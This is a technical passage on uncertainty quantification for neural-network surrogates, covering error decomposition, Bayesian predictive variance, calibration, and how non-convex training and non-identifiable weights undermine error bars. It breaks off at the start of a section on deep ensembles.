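# Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Networks under Non-Convex Training, and Gaussian Processes as an Alternative

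## What would a complete account of a model's uncertainty contain?

Uncertainty quantification estimates how far wrong a prediction may be. It produces an error bar for each prediction, which can be an interval, a standard deviation or a full probability distribution. A textbook formula gives the error bar for simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data, but neural networks have no such formula. A network is a flexible function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights through a partly random search, so different runs can produce different weights. Researchers have proposed many ways to estimate error bars for networks. Gaussian processes are an alternative family of models whose predictive distribution follows from a formula.

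Scientists and engineers meet the problem when they build a surrogate, a fast model fitted to the outputs of a slow simulation. Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, point out that a surrogate adds an error that the full simulation does not have, because it interpolates between a limited number of runs. Suppose a surrogate for a reactor simulation puts the peak fuel temperature 30 degrees below the safety limit. The design passes if the surrogate is accurate to within 5 degrees, but if it is only accurate to within 50, the engineer has to run the full simulation to find out whether the temperature stays below the limit. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, regard a physics result without a reliable uncertainty as incomplete.

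### Fitting a function by a random search

The standard set-up is regression. Each of $N$ observations pairs an input $x_i$ with an output $y_i$, and

$$y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2(x_i)).$$

Here $f$ is the fixed but unknown function that one wants to learn, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise, whose size may vary from input to input. In the reactor example $x$ holds the design settings and $y$ the peak temperature. (A deterministic simulation returns the same output every time, so its noise is close to zero. Laboratory measurements are another matter.)

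A model is a family of candidate functions $f_\theta$, one for each setting of the weights $\theta$. Training looks for weights with a small loss, typically the squared error on the data plus a penalty:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(y_i - f_\theta(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The penalty, or regularisation, discourages large weights and so keeps the fitted function from following the noise too closely.

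Engineers train most networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, analyse its simplest version. Each step draws one training example at random, computes the direction in which the loss on that example falls fastest, and moves the weights a little that way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{t}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_{\theta_t}(x_t), y_t\big),$$

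where $\ell$ is the loss on a single example and $\eta/t$ a step size that shrinks as training goes on. Current practice uses a small random batch in place of the single example. The starting weights are random too. A computer generates all these choices from one number, the seed, so two runs with the same data, code and seed should produce the same network. Two runs with different seeds usually do not.

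How much the seed matters depends on the shape of the loss. A convex loss, such as the squared error of linear regression, is shaped like a bowl. A straight line between any two points on its surface never passes below the surface, and a ball released anywhere rolls down to the same lowest level. A non-convex loss, which neural networks generally have, is more like a mountain range, where the ball's resting place depends on where it starts. Bottou and Bousquet restrict their analysis to convex losses, for which the leading term in the number of SGD steps needed to reach a given accuracy does not depend on the starting weights.

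### Where the error comes from

Bottou and Bousquet also break the error into parts. Take the best predictor that anyone could build from the inputs. On average, a trained model's loss exceeds that predictor's by

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathcal{E}_{\text{app}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{est}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}.$$

The approximation error $\mathcal{E}_{\text{app}}$ arises because the model family may not contain the best predictor, the estimation error $\mathcal{E}_{\text{est}}$ arises because the data are finite, and the optimisation error $\mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}$ arises because training does not reach the minimum of the loss. Enlarging the family lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error. Noise does not appear in the sum because even the best predictor cannot remove it.

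A complete account has to add the noise back and cover the modeller's own choices and any change in conditions between training and use. The terms machine learning usually uses to sort these sources, aleatoric and epistemic, come from older work on probability and engineering reliability. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) surveys attempts to make the distinction precise. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the function itself, due to limited data or knowledge. A further term, procedural uncertainty, refers to the variation in a prediction that comes from the randomness of training, with the data held fixed.

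| Source of error | In the reactor example | Usual label | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the data | Repeated measurements at one setting differ | Aleatoric | Better instruments or extra input variables, but not more of the same data |
| Finite data | Another set of runs would give another fit | Epistemic | More runs, in informative places |
| Model family too narrow | No setting of the weights reproduces the true function | Epistemic, disputed | A richer family |
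| Search misses the best weights | Another seed gives another network | Procedural, usually counted as epistemic | Better optimisation, averaging over seeds |
| Prior and modelling choices | Another penalty or architecture gives another answer | Epistemic, often left out | Domain knowledge, more data |
| Shift in conditions | A query lies outside the range of the runs | Epistemic | Data from the new conditions |

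*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) attributes the search error to the random starting weights and data order, and to the non-convex loss that lets them affect the trained network. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2023) adds that this variability remains even with infinite data. Haußmann and colleagues measure the search error as the average distance, over seeds, between the trained network and the ideal fit to the same dataset. They warn that the sources of uncertainty are not strictly separable, because changing the dataset can also make the search more or less stable.

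Some accounts leave out the narrow-family error for neural networks because a large enough network can approximate almost any function. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, accept this but identify a remaining error that they call estimation bias. Finite data make regularisation necessary, and regularisation moves the average fit away from the truth even when the family contains it. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, reject the argument for leaving the error out, because a flexible network helps only if its inputs include every relevant variable, measured without error, and in many applications they do not.

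### The posterior and the predictive distribution

Bayesian statistics can express several of these sources in one calculation. It describes the unknown weights by a probability distribution. The prior $p(\theta)$ records which weights are plausible before any data arrive, and the likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)$ is the probability of the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ under given weights. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

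$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal{D})}.$$

To predict the output $y_*$ at a new input $x_*$, one averages over all weights in proportion to their posterior probability. The result is the predictive distribution:

$$p(y_* \mid x_*, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y_* \mid x_*, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta.$$

Its variance has two terms:

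$$\mathrm{Var}(y_* \mid x_*, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y_* \mid x_*, \theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{\theta \mid \mathcal{D}}\big(\mathbb{E}[y_* \mid x_*, \theta]\big).$$

The left-hand term is the aleatoric part, which is the average noise. The right-hand term is the epistemic part, which is the disagreement among the functions that are plausible given the data.

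Ordinary training keeps a single point of the posterior. If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance $\sigma^2$ and the prior on each weight is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, then $-\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})$ equals the loss $L(\theta)$ above with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$, up to a constant and a scale factor. A minimum of the loss is therefore a peak, or mode, of the posterior. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) describes standard training as collapsing the distribution to its mode and discarding what an uncertainty estimate would need.

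Even an exact predictive distribution would be an incomplete account of uncertainty, because it assumes that the model family contains the truth and that conditions do not change after training. With little data, it also depends heavily on the prior. It would have no procedural uncertainty, since an exact integral does not depend on a random seed, but any approximation that relies on a random search would reintroduce it.

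### Where the labels overlap

If we record only the results of rolling a fair die, the uncertainty about the next roll looks purely aleatoric. But the roll becomes predictable if we measure the die's starting position and every rotation precisely enough. Gruber and colleagues conclude that we can distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty only relative to a model and a dataset. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) likewise call the split a modelling convention. However, Haußmann and colleagues note that in standard quantum mechanics, no richer model makes radioactive decay predictable.

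Physicists more often sort errors into statistical and systematic than into aleatoric and epistemic, and the two pairs of categories do not correspond one to one. Haußmann and colleagues class intrinsic detector noise as systematic but aleatoric, and the scatter from a small sample as statistical but epistemic.

Authors also disagree about whether the error from too narrow a model family is epistemic, as *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) reports. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* explains why, using the example of a linear model fitted to a non-linear function. Some error remains even with infinite data. It is aleatoric for anyone who defines aleatoric uncertainty as whatever the best model in the family cannot remove, and epistemic for anyone who allows the family to change.

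Researchers also disagree about how to classify procedural uncertainty. Wimmer (2025), in *Representing and Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, classifies it as epistemic. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, treat the seed as another input to a deterministic training procedure, so variation between seeds counts as part of the variation in the data. They find the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty too crude for the number of distinct quantities that researchers attach to it. They instead start from the decision at hand and use its loss function to determine the right measure of uncertainty. For a point prediction under squared error, that measure is the variance.

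*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that uncertainty can be entirely epistemic even when more data does nothing to reduce it, although "epistemic" is usually taken to mean "reducible by more data". Suppose a hidden fair coin has already landed. All the training inputs sit at $x=0$, where the labels are fresh coin flips unrelated to the hidden coin, and the task is to predict the label at $x=1$, which equals the hidden coin. The uncertainty about that label is one full bit, and none of it is aleatoric, since anyone who had seen the hidden coin would know the label. A million further observations at $x=0$ would not reduce this uncertainty, but one observation at $x=1$ would remove it. The example is artificial, but a surrogate whose runs all lie in one corner of the design space is in much the same position. Young also treats the intermediate case, in which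 only a small fraction $\eta$ of new data falls in the informative region and extra samples barely reduce the uncertainty until their number approaches $1/\eta$.

Even in linear regression the two parts do not combine by plain addition. Gruber and colleagues show this with the textbook prediction interval at a new input $x_0$,

$$x_0^\top\hat\beta \;\pm\; t\,\hat\sigma\,\sqrt{1 + x_0^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_0},$$

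where $\hat\beta$ holds the fitted coefficients, $X$ the training inputs, $\hat\sigma$ the estimated noise level and $t$ a factor set by the chosen confidence. The 1 under the root stands for noise and the other term for finite data. Variances still add here, but interval widths do not. The noise level also multiplies both terms, so noisier data widen the epistemic part as well.

### Judging an error bar

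Nobody observes the true uncertainty of a prediction, so tests compare error bars with outcomes on fresh data. The basic test is coverage. A method that outputs intervals $C(x)$ at the nominal level $1-\delta$ has correct coverage if

$$P\big(y_* \in C(x_*)\big) = 1-\delta,$$

where the probability runs over datasets, seeds and test points together. This is an average. Intervals with 90% coverage overall may contain the truth 99% of the time in an easy region and half the time in a hard one. Nor does correct coverage show that the model is right, only that its intervals are wide enough for its errors.

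Calibration asks for agreement at every level: 90% intervals should contain the truth 90% of the time, 50% intervals half the time, and so on. A model can achieve that with very broad distributions, so a good error bar also needs sharpness, meaning that the predictive distribution is narrow. A proper scoring rule rewards both, because its expected value is best when the predictive distribution is the true one. The common choice in regression is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL), where lower is better:

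$$\mathrm{NLL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\hat\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\hat\mu)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the predicted mean and standard deviation. The logarithm penalises a large $\hat\sigma$, and the fraction penalises errors that are large compared with $\hat\sigma$.

Suppose that peak temperatures across reactor designs have a standard deviation of 40 degrees, a surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and both distributions are Gaussian with no systematic offset. Three versions of the surrogate make identical predictions but have different error bars. The last row of the table shows a baseline that uses no surrogate and predicts the average temperature for every design.

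| Model | Actual error (standard deviation) | Stated $\hat\sigma$ | Truth inside the 90% interval | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated surrogate | 2 | 2 | 90% | 2.11 |
| Overconfident surrogate | 2 | 0.5 | 32% | 8.23 |
| Underconfident surrogate | 2 | 10 | nearly 100% | 3.24 |
| Average of all designs | 40 | 40 | 90% | 5.11 |

The three surrogates are equally accurate by any measure, but the overconfident one has the worst negative log-likelihood (NLL), worse even than that of a constant guess with errors twenty times as large.

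For a given mean squared error, the average NLL is lowest when $\hat\sigma^2$ equals that error, whatever its cause. When a network trained on the NLL outputs both a mean and $\hat\sigma(x)$, errors in the mean can therefore inflate its noise estimate. Where the predicted mean is off by $b$, the best-scoring variance is $\sigma^2 + b^2$. Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this on a one-dimensional problem, $y = \sin\!\big(1/(5(x+0.16)^3)\big)$ plus noise of variance $x^4$. The function is hard to learn and the noise slight for $x$ below 0.4, while above 0.4 the function is simple and the noise heavy. They fitted a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained from different seeds whose disagreement serves as the epistemic estimate. Below 0.4, regularisation kept the networks from recovering the function, and the ensemble's aleatoric estimate was too high while its epistemic estimate stayed low.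 An engineer relying on these estimates would order no further runs below 0.4, where they were most needed.

Other methods besides ensembles also blur the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. According to ICLR Blogposts, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the two estimates for twelve methods, including Gaussian processes, and found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for every method.

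## Why does non-convex, random training stand in the way?

Linear regression has a textbook error bar because its loss has a single minimum, and a formula gives its position. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients, shows how the error bar follows from that formula. The model is $f_\beta(x) = x^\top\beta$ and the loss is

$$L(\beta) = \lVert y - X\beta\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2,$$

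where the rows of $X$ hold the inputs, $y$ holds the outputs and $\lambda$ is positive. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\hat\beta = A y, \qquad A = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top.$$

The matrix in brackets always has an inverse, so there is exactly one solution, wherever the search starts. The estimate is a fixed linear function of the data, which makes it easy to work out how noise in the data affects it. If the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ and the true function is $x^\top\beta^*$, the prediction at a new input $x_0$ is Gaussian too, with

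$$\mathbb{E}[x_0^\top\hat\beta] = x_0^\top A X\beta^*, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(x_0^\top\hat\beta) = \sigma^2\, x_0^\top A A^\top x_0.$$

This is the sampling distribution, the spread of predictions over all the datasets that the noise could have produced. The penalty also shifts its mean slightly away from the truth, and a careful calculation of the interval includes that shift. With one input variable measured at $x = 1, 2, \dots, 10$, noise of standard deviation 0.1 and a negligible penalty, the standard error of the slope is $0.1/\sqrt{385}$, or about 0.005.

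Smooth non-linear models have no such exact result, but with enough data an approximate one takes its place:

$$\hat\theta \approx \mathcal{N}\big(\theta^*,\; I(\theta^*)^{-1}/n\big).$$

Here $\theta^*$ holds the true weights, $n$ is the number of observations, and the Fisher information $I$ is a matrix that measures how well one observation, on average, distinguishes nearby weight settings. The approximation requires that only one weight setting is correct, that training ends at the minimum next to it, and that $I$ is invertible. A neural network trained by SGD can violate all three requirements.

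### The argument in the literature

Du, Barut and Jin (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification in CNN Through the Bootstrap of Convex Neural Networks*, make the argument for image classifiers. They start from the bootstrap, a classical method that needs no formula for the error bar. The user draws many new datasets from the original one by sampling its examples with replacement, refits the model to each, and takes the spread of the fits as the error bar. In ridge regression, that spread comes only from changes in the data. When the loss is non-convex, nobody knows whether each refit has reached its best weights, so the spread mixes the effect of the data with the effect of the search for weights, which may widen the intervals.

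Starting each refit from the previous solution would save time but invalidate the result. Training would settle in the minimum nearest to that solution, which depends on examples that the new dataset may not contain. Du and colleagues avoid this problem by bootstrapping a convex relaxation of the network.

Researchers who build surrogates for partial differential equations (PDEs) have run into the same obstacle, particularly in operator learning. There the surrogate maps one whole function to another, for example a material's conductivity at every point to the temperature at every point. Nelsen and Stuart (2024), in *Operator Learning Using Random Features*, write that non-convex training hinders the development of uncertainty quantification for neural operators, the networks that people use for this task. They propose a simpler model,

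$$F_\alpha(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_j\, \varphi(a;\theta_j),$$

where $a$ is the input function and each $\varphi(\cdot\,;\theta_j)$ is a random feature, a map whose internal settings $\theta_j$ a computer draws at random and then leaves alone. Training adjusts only the coefficients $\alpha_j$. The loss is quadratic in them, so the problem is ridge regression again. *Operator Learning*, a review from the same year, makes the contrast with full gradient training explicit. For random features, *Operator Learning* (2024) notes, error guarantees can take into account the limited data, the limited number of parameters and the optimisation.

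Others make a narrower claim, about accuracy, not error bars. Many theorems show that some neural operator approximates the target well, but Liao, Needell and Schaeffer (2025), in *Cauchy Random Features for Operator Learning in Sobolev Space*, point out that this does not guarantee that anyone can obtain that network in practice. Adcock, Griebel and Maier (2026), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Gaussian Sobolev Operators*, raise the same doubt about practical optimisation routines. They instead fit a polynomial surrogate by weighted least squares and can bound its total error, including the error from compressing the inputs and outputs, from using a limited number of polynomial terms, and from noise. Bona-Pellissier, Meanti and colleagues (2026), in *PIKS*, consider networks whose loss also penalises violations of a known PDE. They acknowledge recent progress on error estimates for such networks,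 but attribute the lack of a full characterisation to the highly non-convex optimisation.

All of these authors propose an alternative to standard networks, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty. Zhang, Propp and colleagues (2026) also propose an alternative in *Structure-Preserving Neural Surrogates with Tractable Uncertainty Quantification*, but they make the point more mildly. They accept that the existing methods for networks can be effective, and object that these methods usually lack the closed-form error bounds available for Gaussian processes.

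### Can the search miss the best weights?

It can, and Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025), in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, prove it for a broad class of networks. In its simplest form, their theorem makes four assumptions:

- The network is fully connected and has at least one hidden layer. Its width and depth are otherwise arbitrary.
- The activation function, which each hidden neuron applies to its input, is continuous and has a continuous derivative except at finitely many points. It is not constant overall but is constant on some interval. The popular ReLU function, $\max(z, 0)$, qualifies because it is flat for negative $z$. The hyperbolic tangent does not.
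- The inputs lie in a bounded box, and the average output really does depend on the input.
- The starting weights are independent Gaussian draws, and training is plain SGD on the squared error, with any batch sizes and any step sizes.

Write $R(\theta)$ for the expected squared error on fresh data and $\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots$ for the weights that training passes through. Then

$$P\Big(\inf_{t} R(\theta_t) \;>\; \inf_{\theta} R(\theta)\Big) > 0.$$

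There is a positive probability that the network's error stays above the lowest achievable error by a gap that further training steps never close. More general versions of the theorem cover other losses, other random starts, and Adam, the most common variant of SGD.

The proof relies on inactive neurons. Suppose a ReLU neuron starts with weights that make its input negative everywhere in the box. Its output is then zero for every $x$, and so is the gradient with respect to its incoming weights, so SGD never changes them. If a whole layer starts out like this, the network gives the same output for every input throughout training, and therefore cannot be the best fit to a target that varies.

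This becomes less likely as the hidden layer gets wider. Suppose the input $x$ is a single number between 0 and 1, and the weight $w$ and offset $b$ of each neuron are drawn from a standard Gaussian. The neuron $\max(wx + b, 0)$ is inactive on the whole interval if $b$ and $w + b$ are both negative, which has probability 3/8. All $m$ neurons of a single hidden layer are therefore inactive with probability $(3/8)^m$, which is about 1 in 18,000 for ten neurons and less than $10^{-42}$ for a hundred.

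This failure is therefore not a practical threat to a wide network, although the search may fail in other ways. Do and colleagues themselves call the conclusion weak, because the theorem does not indicate how likely SGD is to miss the lowest error. They show that this probability approaches one for certain very deep networks, for example when the width stays fixed and the depth grows without limit. The theorem also requires a target that varies, since SGD reaches the lowest error with probability one when the target is constant.

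Some convergence proofs exist, but they cover restricted cases. *Convergence Guarantees for Gradient-Based Training of Neural PDE Solvers* (2025) proves that gradient training converges for both linear and non-linear PDEs. For non-linear PDEs, the proof applies to a two-layer network whose inner layer is kept fixed, as in a random feature model. It remains an open problem whether training converges when every weight is trained or when the network is deeper. It is also not known when training ends at a local minimum and when at a global one.

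For error bars, failing to find the best weights is a less serious problem than having several good solutions that training could reach. If training always stopped at the same slightly inferior function, we could measure how inferior it was from its error on held-out data, and how much it varied from dataset to dataset by refitting on simulated data.

### Two fits that disagree

A model with a single weight is enough to show this. Let the true function be $\sin(x)$, measured at $x = 1, 2, \dots, 10$ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The model is $f_w(x) = \sin(wx)$, and the prior on $w$ is flat between 0 and 10.

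The weight $w = 1$ fits the data, since it is the true one. But $w = 1 + 2\pi \approx 7.283$ fits them exactly as well. At any whole number $x$,

$$\sin\big((1 + 2\pi)x\big) = \sin(x + 2\pi x) = \sin(x),$$

because adding whole turns does not change a sine. The two functions therefore agree at every measured input, whatever the noise happened to be, and the posterior has two modes of equal height and equal width. Between the measured inputs the functions are very different. At $x = 0.5$ the first gives $\sin(0.5) = 0.479$ and the second gives $\sin(0.5 + \pi) = -0.479$.

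Now suppose that someone has found one of the modes and wants an error bar. The standard recipe uses the curvature of the loss at the minimum. A sharply curved minimum means that small changes in $w$ spoil the fit, so the data determine $w$ closely. Here the recipe gives

$$\frac{1}{s_w^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{10} x_i^2\cos^2(w x_i) \approx \frac{218.7}{0.01},$$

so the standard deviation of the weight is $s_w \approx 0.0068$. Multiplying by the sensitivity of the prediction to $w$, which is $0.5\,|\cos(0.5w)| \approx 0.44$, yields an error of about 0.003 at $x = 0.5$. The calculation comes out the same at both modes.

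| At $x = 0.5$ | Prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature at $w = 1$ | 0.479 | 0.003 |
| Curvature at $w = 1 + 2\pi$ | −0.479 | 0.003 |
| Full posterior | 0 | 0.479 |

The full posterior's standard deviation is about 160 times the estimate from the curvature. A run that ends at the wrong mode misses the true value by 0.96, more than 300 of its own standard deviations. The Laplace approximation has the same error because it places a Gaussian at one mode. Even the full posterior's mean and standard deviation describe it poorly, because the mean is 0, a value neither function takes at that point.

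The loss also has poorer minima. One lies near $w = 1.8$, where the squared errors sum to about 8.7, compared with roughly 0.1 at the two good weights. Gradient descent with small steps from a random starting weight between 0 and 10 reaches one of the good minima less than one time in five. Failed runs are easy to spot because their training loss is too high, but the training loss cannot be used to distinguish between the two good weights, 1 and 7.283.

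More measurements at whole numbers would never resolve the ambiguity, for the same reason that more coin flips at $x = 0$ did not help in Young's example. One measurement at $x = 0.5$ would resolve it, and so would a prior that ruled out weights above 5. The example is somewhat contrived because its inputs are evenly spaced, and irregular spacing would usually remove the ambiguity. But real networks have far more ways to fit the same data while giving different predictions elsewhere.

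With one weight, a computer can find both modes by evaluating the posterior on a grid of a few thousand values of $w$. But with a hundred weights, a grid with just ten values per weight needs $10^{100}$ evaluations. In *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation*, Fisher, Herbst and colleagues (2026) discuss surrogates that predict the energies of and forces on atoms. They write that sampling the many-moded posterior of a Bayesian network is generally intractable, and that approximations built on one mode are particularly prone to overconfidence. They add that Gaussian processes can also be overconfident, because realistic data seldom satisfy their assumptions.

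Calculating the posterior exactly may be impossible for networks with more than one layer. *Approximate Bayesian Neural Operators* (2022) derives the posterior of a single-layer neural operator analytically, as a Gaussian process, but needs approximations for deeper ones.

### Many weights, one function

Counting modes exaggerates the problem, because different modes often represent the same function. Consider the model $f(x) = abx$, a network with two weights and no activation function, fitted to plenty of data whose true slope is 4. With a slight penalty on large weights, the loss has two minima, close to $a = b = 2$ and $a = b = -2$. It is non-convex because the point halfway between them, $a = b = 0$, fits badly. Yet both minima represent the same function, close to $4x$, so the predictions don't depend on which one training finds.

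Without the penalty there is a whole curve of minima, since $a = 1$, $b = 4$ works just as well as $a = 8$, $b = 0.5$. Statisticians call such weights non-identifiable: no amount of data can determine them, because different weights give the same function. This is where the Fisher information fails. In regression with Gaussian noise it equals

$$I(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)^\top\big],$$

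and for the two-weight model this becomes

$$I(a,b) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}{\sigma^2}\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant is $a^2b^2 - (ab)^2 = 0$, so the matrix is singular (it has no inverse), and the large-sample formula for the error in the weights requires the inverse. The product $ab$, however, is as well determined as the slope in ordinary regression.

Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, works out how this affects the posterior of a small, real network. Bayesian statistics has its own large-sample result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Under suitable conditions, including an invertible Fisher information matrix, the posterior approaches a Gaussian around the true weights whose width shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. When the matrix is not invertible, the posterior may still concentrate on a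 single function, but generally not on a single setting of the weights.

The network has one hidden layer of $M$ ReLU neurons and a penalty on the squared weights:

$$f_{\mathbf w}(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{2,m}\,\phi(w_{1,m}^\top x), \qquad \phi(z) = \max(z, 0).$$

Rügamer assumes that the network can represent the true function. Suppose first that it has exactly as many neurons, $M$, as the true function needs. The penalty selects one balance between incoming and outgoing weights, which could otherwise be traded against each other as in the two-weight example. The neurons can still be reordered, because swapping two neurons and their weights changes the list of weights but not the network's output. With unlimited data, the posterior therefore consists of $M!$ equally probable points, which is 120 for five neurons and more than 3.6 million for ten. They all give the same predictions, so the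 variance of the function is zero even though the variance of the weights is not.

If the network has more neurons than it needs, a second kind of freedom appears. Several neurons can split the work of one true neuron with weights $w_1^*$ and $w_2^*$. Each copy $m$ takes a share $c_m \ge 0$, the shares add up to one, and the copy's weights are $\sqrt{c_m}\,w_1^*$ and $\sqrt{c_m}\,w_2^*$. Since $\phi(cz) = c\,\phi(z)$ for positive $c$, the copies add up to the original:

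$$\sum_m \sqrt{c_m}\,w_2^*\,\phi\big(\sqrt{c_m}\,w_1^{*\top}x\big) = \sum_m c_m\,w_2^*\,\phi(w_1^{*\top}x) = w_2^*\,\phi(w_1^{*\top}x).$$

The penalty does not change either, because the squared weights of the copies add up to those of the original neuron. Since neither the data nor the penalty favours one division over another, the posterior stays spread out along continuous surfaces even with infinite data. Rügamer derives the distribution of the shares, a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter $(p+1)/2$, where $p$ is the number of inputs. With five inputs and two copies, each share averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.19.

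Rügamer also tested the theory on simulated data from a network with five hidden neurons, using between 64 and 16,384 observations. Each posterior sampling run began at a separately trained network. When the fitted network also had five neurons, the predictions converged on the true function as the data grew, and the variance of the weights within a single mode vanished, but their total variance across modes stayed constant. In wider networks, with up to 40 neurons, the shares followed the predicted distribution closely. Individual runs moved along the surfaces but hardly ever swapped neurons.

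Anyone who needs only predictions can ignore this kind of uncertainty, but it matters for methods that use the weights themselves. One of Rügamer's tests looked at continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another while protecting the weights that earlier tasks depend on. The extra variance distorted the estimates of which weights were important, which made the updates too restrictive. Correcting for it helped the network adapt.

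The exact results are limited to networks with one hidden layer, although Rügamer expects similar arguments to apply to deeper ones. More importantly, the reordering result applies only to networks that already represent the true function. It does not cover minima that fit the training data but represent a different function, like the second mode in the sine example.

### Do different seeds give different functions?

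Because of the symmetries, networks trained from two different seeds may be relabelled copies that compute the same function, in which case training several networks reveals nothing new. They may also compute functions that disagree. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019), an early and influential paper, tested this on image classifiers. Networks trained from different starting weights had similar accuracy but disagreed about many individual images. Snapshots saved during a single run agreed with each other much more.

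More recent evidence also suggests that the modes are not all relabellings of one function, though some of it is indirect. Gillis and Trappenberg surveyed uncertainty methods and found that those covering several modes consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates. That would be hard to explain if the modes all represented the same function, because averaging identical functions adds nothing.

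Networks trained on the same data can make very different predictions. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) trains 100 networks, each with its own seed, on the same two data points. The networks have a single hidden layer, with 700 neurons in one version of the experiment and 1,000 in another. A Gaussian process approximates the distribution of the trained networks over seeds, and its 95% band shows how far their predictions spread for inputs between $-10$ and $10$. Two points determine very little of a function on that interval, so the rest depends on the random starting weights.

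The trained model can depend on where training starts even when the loss is convex. Suppose we fit the straight line $f(x) = ax + b$ to a single observation, $y = 2$ at $x = 1$. The squared error $(a + b - 2)^2$ is convex, but every pair with $a + b = 2$ minimises it. Gradient descent changes $a$ and $b$ by equal amounts, so it preserves their initial difference. From $a = b = 0$ it ends at $a = b = 1$, and from $a = 2$, $b = -2$ it ends at $a = 3$, $b = -1$. Both lines fit the observation exactly, but at $x = 3$ the first predicts 4 and the second predicts 8. The penalty in ridge regression prevents this by leaving only one minimum.

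In Rügamer's simulations, however, separately trained networks did end up as relabelled copies of one function when data were plentiful and the network matched the true function. The seed's effect therefore depends on how tightly the data constrain the function. A surrogate trained on thousands of simulations of a smooth response might hardly depend on its seed within the range of those simulations but depend on it heavily outside that range.

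A nonzero spread over seeds can also be too small. *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026) uses networks to reconstruct a parton distribution function, which describes how the constituents of a proton share its momentum. The test data come from a known function, so the error can be measured. An ensemble underestimated this error when its members were all trained on the same noisy version of the data, because their disagreement could not show how the result would change with different noise.

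### Non-convexity, randomness and non-identifiability

Fixing the seed makes training a deterministic function of the data. The result then has a sampling distribution, as in ridge regression, although there is no formula for it. But a sine fit that always starts at $w = 7$ will still end near 7.283, and its prediction at $x = 0.5$ will be wrong every time, with the same tiny error bar. The second mode exists even without randomness, and varying the starting weight is how one would discover it.

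Random features, by contrast, keep the randomness but remove the non-convexity. Two seeds give two different sets of features and so two different surrogates. Randomness on its own is manageable because the difference between the surrogates is an ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the number of features grows and can be provably bounded.

Non-convexity is the larger obstacle. It prevents any general guarantee that the search has found the best weights, a point Do and colleagues make rigorous. It also allows separate modes with different predictions, and a single run finds only one of them. This second effect makes error bars less reliable than the first does. In the sine example, the error bar is too small by a factor of 160 even when the search succeeds completely and the Fisher information is well behaved at both modes.

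Non-identifiable weights make the standard formulas for the error in the weights unusable, but they do not harm predictions if all the equivalent weights give the same function everywhere. The problem arises when different weights give functions that agree only on the training data. This is due to a shortage of data and also affects convex models. For example, many lines pass through a single point. For a linear model with a Gaussian prior, however, a formula gives the probability of every line that fits, whereas a network's competing functions have to be found by training, one run at a time.

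## Can training many networks recover the uncertainty?

A single training run finds only one of the functions that fit the data, so a deep ensemble trains several networks to find more. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed this method as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, and it is still the usual baseline for new methods.

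### How a deep ensemble works

The recipe has three steps:

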